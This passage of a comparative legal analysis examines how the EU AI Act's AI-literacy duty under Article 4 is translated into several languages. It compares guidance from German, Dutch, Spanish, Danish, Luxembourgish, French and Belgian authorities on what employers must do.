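The difficult case lies in between. Suppose the insurer noticed, gave her another session that did not help, and left her on claims because the department was short of staff. A lawyer relying on *nach besten Kräften* would argue that the insurer could have moved her to other work or had a colleague check her decisions. A lawyer relying on *nella misura del possibile* would answer that the department had too few staff to do either. The parties would therefore have more to argue about over the qualifier than over the noun. The court would still have to choose one standard for the whole EU.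 It would probably side with the policyholder, since checking one handler's files is a small burden compared with the harm of wrongly refusing to pay for a collapsed ceiling.

The amended text drops the "sufficient level", and with it most of the argument about the noun. The remaining argument is about the kind of training. If the insurer had offered only a lecture on how the system works, a German claimant could argue that a lecture does little to develop *Kompetenz*, and a Danish claimant could argue this even more strongly about *færdigheder* ("skills"). An English-speaking claimant could make the same argument from the word "skills" in the definition. This insurer has a good answer in any language because its handlers practised on real files.

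The insurer's response to the handler's mistakes could still matter. The new text, like the old one, requires organisations to take their staff's knowledge and experience into account, and an employer that knows its training has failed knows more about both. "Support" may not require the insurer to keep trying until she succeeds, but repeating the same session would be hard to defend as a measure suited to her.

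## How national guidance and debate use the words

Few employers will argue about Article 4 in court. Most learn what it requires from a regulator's website, a trade association or a company that sells courses. These organisations use the national words for AI literacy more freely than a judge could. If the choice of word has had any effect so far, it should show in their advice.

### Germany

The Bundesnetzagentur's *KI-Kompetenzen nach Artikel 4 KI-Verordnung* ("AI competences under Article 4 of the AI Act") is a non-binding paper from June 2025 on the original version of the article. The agency regulates Germany's energy and telecommunications networks, and a ministerial decree of April 2025 gave it the job of preparing for the AI Act.

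The paper recommends four *Grundsteine* ("cornerstones"). An organisation should find out who works with which AI systems, for what purpose and at what risk. It should then design measures to fit those people and systems, refresh them regularly, and keep records. The agency prefers content that builds in stages and covers law and ethics as well as technology, but it leaves the format open, from self-study to a multi-stage programme. It recommends refreshers partly because the concept of *KI-Kompetenz* may change over time.

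Like the Commission, the agency does not ask for a standard course, a certificate or an AI officer, and it adds that the Act does not provide for regular advance checks by supervisors. Because of its warning about the duty of care, it recommends keeping records so that an organisation can show at any time that it complied with Article 4. The records should cover the type of measure, its content and length, and who took part.

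The paper's summary makes the duty sound easier than it was. It says organisations can decide for themselves how to ensure *KI-Kompetenz* "nach bestem Wissen und Gewissen" ("to the best of their knowledge and conscience"), a German formula for acting in good faith, which an employer can do without trying very hard. The law said *nach besten Kräften* ("to the best of their powers"), which the paper quotes correctly on its next page.

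The Bundesnetzagentur's English page now follows the amended article. The agency has merged refreshers and records into one cornerstone, leaving three cornerstones in total, and now also states that the Act does not require a guaranteed level of AI literacy. However, the old list, with its advice on "ensuring AI literacy", remains further down, so an employer who reads the whole page will find both versions of the duty.

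### The Netherlands

*Aan de slag met AI-geletterdheid* ("Getting started with AI literacy") is dated February 2025, three months before the Commission Q&A. It comes from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection regulator, which also coordinates the supervision of AI and algorithms. A note in the paper quotes the Dutch text of the original Article 4, which required organisations to see to "een toereikend niveau van AI-geletterdheid" ("an adequate level of AI literacy") "zoveel als mogelijk" ("as much as possible").

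The paper sets out a plan in four steps, to run over several years:

1. **Identify.** List the organisation's AI systems and their risks, perhaps starting from the register of data processing kept under data-protection law, and survey what employees already know.
2. **Set objectives.** Decide what each person needs to know, giving priority to the riskiest systems.
3. **Implement.** Provide training, put AI literacy on the agenda at every level and, especially in large organisations, consider appointing an AI officer.
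4. **Evaluate.** Use audits, reports or a repeat survey to check progress, then set new objectives.

The paper uses a university to illustrate the second step. A lecturer who prepares teaching material with generative AI should understand how the system produces its output and that it may contain prejudices and errors. Personnel staff who use an online profiling test to select students for a prestigious programme need to know enough about the test's risks and proper use, because the result can matter a great deal to applicants.

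The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verder bouwen aan AI-geletterdheid* (2025) ("Building further on AI literacy") followed in October. It keeps the four steps and adds lessons from a call for input and a seminar. It also summarises, with credit, the Commission Q&A, including the answers that organisations need not measure each person's level or obtain certificates. The authority still wants "concrete, meetbare doelen" ("concrete, measurable goals"), an overview of what employees know, and directors who understand AI themselves. It advises more attention to literacy where systems act more autonomously. Both papers explain the original article.

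### Spain

AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, largely reproduces the Commission Q&A on its English page about Article 4, including answers on how the Commission trains its own staff and how the AI Office supports EU agencies, which are of little use to a Spanish company. In June 2026 the page still covered the original version of Article 4. Its introduction uses "implementers" for deployers and, like the Commission's summary, leaves out "to their best extent".

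Nothing on the page suggests lessons for beginners, though the word *alfabetización* might. This is weak evidence about the Spanish word because the page is in English and the Commission wrote most of it.

### Denmark

The undated guidance from Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the digital government agency, is also older than the Q&A, because it refers to AI Office guidance still to come during 2025. The agency divides *AI-færdigheder* ("AI skills") into technological, practical and ethical skills. Only the practical skills, which consist of being able to use a system as intended, are abilities in the ordinary sense. The agency describes the other two kinds as *forståelse* ("understanding"), and the ethical skills include noticing discrimination and thinking about it.

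The Danish guidance has four steps too. An organisation maps its uses of AI, identifies the employees involved, decides which skills each role needs and plans its measures. These employees include people whom AI affects only indirectly. Suggested measures range from e-learning and newsletters to in-house "AI-færdighedsambassadører" ("AI skills ambassadors"). Some people already have the skills when they are hired, so the agency expects employers to judge case by case who needs more.

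### France and Luxembourg

French public bodies and associations use the legal term inconsistently. CDG 14's *Comment encadrer l'IA dans les Collectivités territoriales ?* (2026), a guide for local authorities from a public body in Calvados, lists *maîtrise de l'IA* ("mastery of AI") as a general obligation alongside the ban on prohibited systems. In its calendar of the Act's deadlines, Clusif (2026), an information-security association, puts the same duty under the heading "sensibilisation" ("awareness-raising"), which implies less than mastery.

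The other sense of *maîtrise*, control, also appears in commentary. *Article 4 du Règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Walle, 2024) links the concept to human control of AI.

The effect is much stronger in Luxembourg. *How do organizations ensure control over AI?*, from the data protection authority (CNPD), closely follows the French term in its English. It uses "AI control obligation", "mastery", "proficiency" and "real command of AI", but where it quotes Article 4 in a footnote, the same term becomes "AI knowledge". Someone who read only the title would expect advice on keeping AI systems in check. By contrast, the Dutch authority's English edition of its second paper, *Building AI literacy* (2025), uses the Act's English term.

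The CNPD advises employers to work through the factors listed in Article 4 and then draw up a regular training plan for staff. Employees who know only the basic functions may need an introduction to machine learning or algorithms, while more advanced colleagues could have "expert" training. The CNPD cites the Commission Q&A throughout. Because the Q&A includes clients among the "other persons", the CNPD concludes, unusually, that a deployer could ask its AI provider for training.

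The CNPD also looked at the Commission's collection of company practices, as it stood on 28 March 2025. Companies most often judged their programmes by participants' satisfaction and by how many employees had finished. Neither is a good measure of what employees learned. Some companies also measured progress in knowledge and skills. The CNPD recommends using suitable indicators, but acknowledges that the Act does not expressly require them.

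It makes the common mistake of quoting the €35 million maximum penalty. It makes a better point about fines for other breaches of the Act. An authority must consider how responsible the organisation was when setting a fine, so the authority could check whether poorly prepared staff had contributed to the breach.

### Belgium

Belgium should be the best place to compare the terms for "AI literacy", because one authority there addresses speakers of French, Dutch and German. But the English version of *Useful AI information for the sector*, from the telecoms regulator BIPT, gives no advice of its own on Article 4. It links to other organisations' material, including the Commission Q&A and a guide from the technology federation Agoria.

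Other Belgian texts about the same duty do not keep to the legal terms of their languages. Febelfin Academy's French course for bank employees, *La littératie en IA pour le secteur financier*, uses *littératie* ("literacy"), a word absent from the French version of the Act. Smals Research, which works on IT for Belgian public bodies, titles its Dutch page "Beheersing van AI" ("Mastery of AI") but also uses "AI literacy" and *AI-geletterdheid* in the text.

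*L'impact de l'intelligence artificielle sur la vie privée* (2026), a brochure from the Belgian data protection authority (Autorité de protection des données), uses *maîtrise* for basic knowledge of AI. It belongs to a series meant partly to "augmenter la maîtrise de l'IA" ("increase mastery of AI"). It is for citizens with no technical or legal knowledge and compares training an AI model to writing a cake recipe. The brochure does not explain Article 4, but it shows that officials can apply *maîtrise* to beginners without seeing a contradiction.

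### The "training duty" and other shortcuts

In everyday use, writers often shorten the official terms. Spanish writers shorten *alfabetización en materia de IA* to *alfabetización en IA*, and Portuguese business writers use *literacia em IA* or keep "AI literacy" in English. Readers are unlikely to mistake these forms for a different duty.

Describing Article 4 as a duty to train is more misleading. Fraunhofer FIT's *KI-Kompetenzen stärken* (2025), a press release announcing the German research institute's own assessment and training programme, says the Act obliges companies to give targeted training ("gezielt zu schulen") to all employees who come into contact with AI. Article 4 requires "measures" and mentions training only as part of the background that organisations must take into account. A supervised trial period or a good set of worked examples could also be a measure.

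The Commission has added to the confusion with its Q&A. One question, which AESIA repeats, is about the format of "a mandatory AI training in companies". The Commission answers that the AI Office does not intend to impose mandatory training, but a reader who skims the questions may conclude the opposite.

Training is the most familiar measure and the easiest to sell, which is a likelier reason for this shortcut than the national nouns. If the nouns explained it, the shortcut should be most natural in Spanish or Italian, where the noun can mean teaching, and not in German, where *Kompetenz* is something a person has. The Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK) does distinguish literacy from training, listing existing "awareness-, geletterdheids- en trainingsprogramma's" ("awareness, literacy and training programmes") in its blueprint for an AI literacy programme.

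Paraphrases can also add to the definition. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) says in Dutch that employees must have "de nodige verantwoordelijkheid" ("the necessary responsibility") as well as knowledge and skills. Responsibility is not in the definition, and an employer would have to assign it rather than teach it.

Several Dutch publications explain the term without contesting it. The consultancy PBLQ (2025) calls *AI-geletterdheid* a "nieuwe concept" ("new concept") and devotes part of a white paper to its origin. The government site NL Digital Government calls AI literacy "an umbrella term" for knowledge and skills that includes social, ethical and practical aspects. Dutch readers apparently need an explanation even though the Dutch word is close to the English one.

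### Does the word shape the advice?

If the noun determined what authorities ask for, the CNPD, whose term means "mastery", would be the most demanding, and the Dutch authority, whose term means "literacy", would be among the least demanding.

| Guidance | Noun | Relation to the Commission Q&A | Advice that the Q&A does not contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, first paper | Literacy | Earlier | Plan over several years, staff survey, possibly an AI officer |
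| Digitaliseringsstyrelsen | Skills | Earlier | Three types of skill, ambassadors |
| Bundesnetzagentur, 2025 paper | Competence | Later, links to it | Content in stages, regular refreshers |
| CNPD | Mastery | Later, cites it throughout | Indicators of progress |
| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, second paper | Literacy | Later, summarises it | Measurable goals, involvement of directors |
| AESIA | Literacy, in its English page | Largely a copy | None of substance |

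Stronger words for "literacy" tend to appear in less demanding guidance. The Dutch papers describe the most elaborate programme, while the CNPD's "real command of AI" means training suited to each group of employees. The German paper uses *Kompetenz* but does not require proof that anyone has become competent.

The Q&A is an obvious explanation for the similarities. AESIA copied it, BIPT links to it, and the CNPD and the second Dutch paper openly rely on it. The German paper's list of basic requirements also closely resembles the Commission's. These sources are therefore weak independent evidence that the noun does not matter, because authorities that start from the same text will tend to agree whichever noun their languages use.

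The first Dutch paper and the Danish guidance are more useful here, because neither could have relied on the published Q&A. They use different nouns, "literacy" and "skills", but set out similar plans: list the systems, look at the people, decide what each role needs, and act. The Dutch paper also uses the English phrase "one size fits all", to deny that one set of measures suits everyone, months before it appeared in the Q&A. The Commission had published its first examples of company practice in early February 2025 and held a webinar later that month, so the authorities may not have worked in complete isolation. The simplest explanation, though, is that turning Article 4's list of factors into steps produces something like these plans in any language.

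Changes over time support the same conclusion. When the law changed, the Bundesnetzagentur stopped describing the duty as guaranteeing a level of AI literacy, although the German term stayed the same. The Dutch authority also kept its term for AI literacy, but its second paper adopted the Commission's answers on measuring and certificates.

Some evidence points the other way. In *KI-Kompetenz*, slides for a Bundesnetzagentur event, Bünnings (2025) says that chatbot users should know that answers may be incomplete or wrong, and know strategies for reducing that risk. The European Commission, in its answer about ChatGPT, asks only that employers inform staff of such risks. Bünnings asks for something closer to an ability, as one would expect from the word *Kompetenz*. But the second Dutch paper also includes the ability to recognise and reduce risks, under the heading of literacy.

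The nouns more clearly affect how writers present the subject. *Kompetenz* lends itself to a list of skills, and Fraunhofer FIT's programme first records a company's existing *KI-Kompetenzen*, in the plural, then builds on them. The Danish agency sorts its material into kinds of skill, and the CNPD presents a staff-training duty as a question of control. The first Dutch paper begins with citizens and "maatschappelijke weerbaarheid" ("the resilience of society"), which suits a word associated with schools and public life.

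Even these effects have other possible causes. The Dutch authority also recommends an inventory of knowledge, without the word "competence", and the Belgian brochure uses the term "mastery" but addresses citizens. An authority's other work seems to matter at least as much as the wording. The Dutch regulator works mainly on personal data, so it suggests starting from the register of data processing. It published its first paper as an annex to a report on the risks of AI and algorithms in society.

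For the Dutch university, the choice of noun makes little practical difference. Whichever authority's advice it followed, it would list both systems, give the lecturer a basic understanding of errors and bias in generated text, and prepare the personnel staff more thoroughly because their system affects applicants. A Dutch adviser might add a survey of all employees, and a German one would insist on a dated attendance list, but the words *geletterdheid* and *Kompetenz* would not justify either addition.
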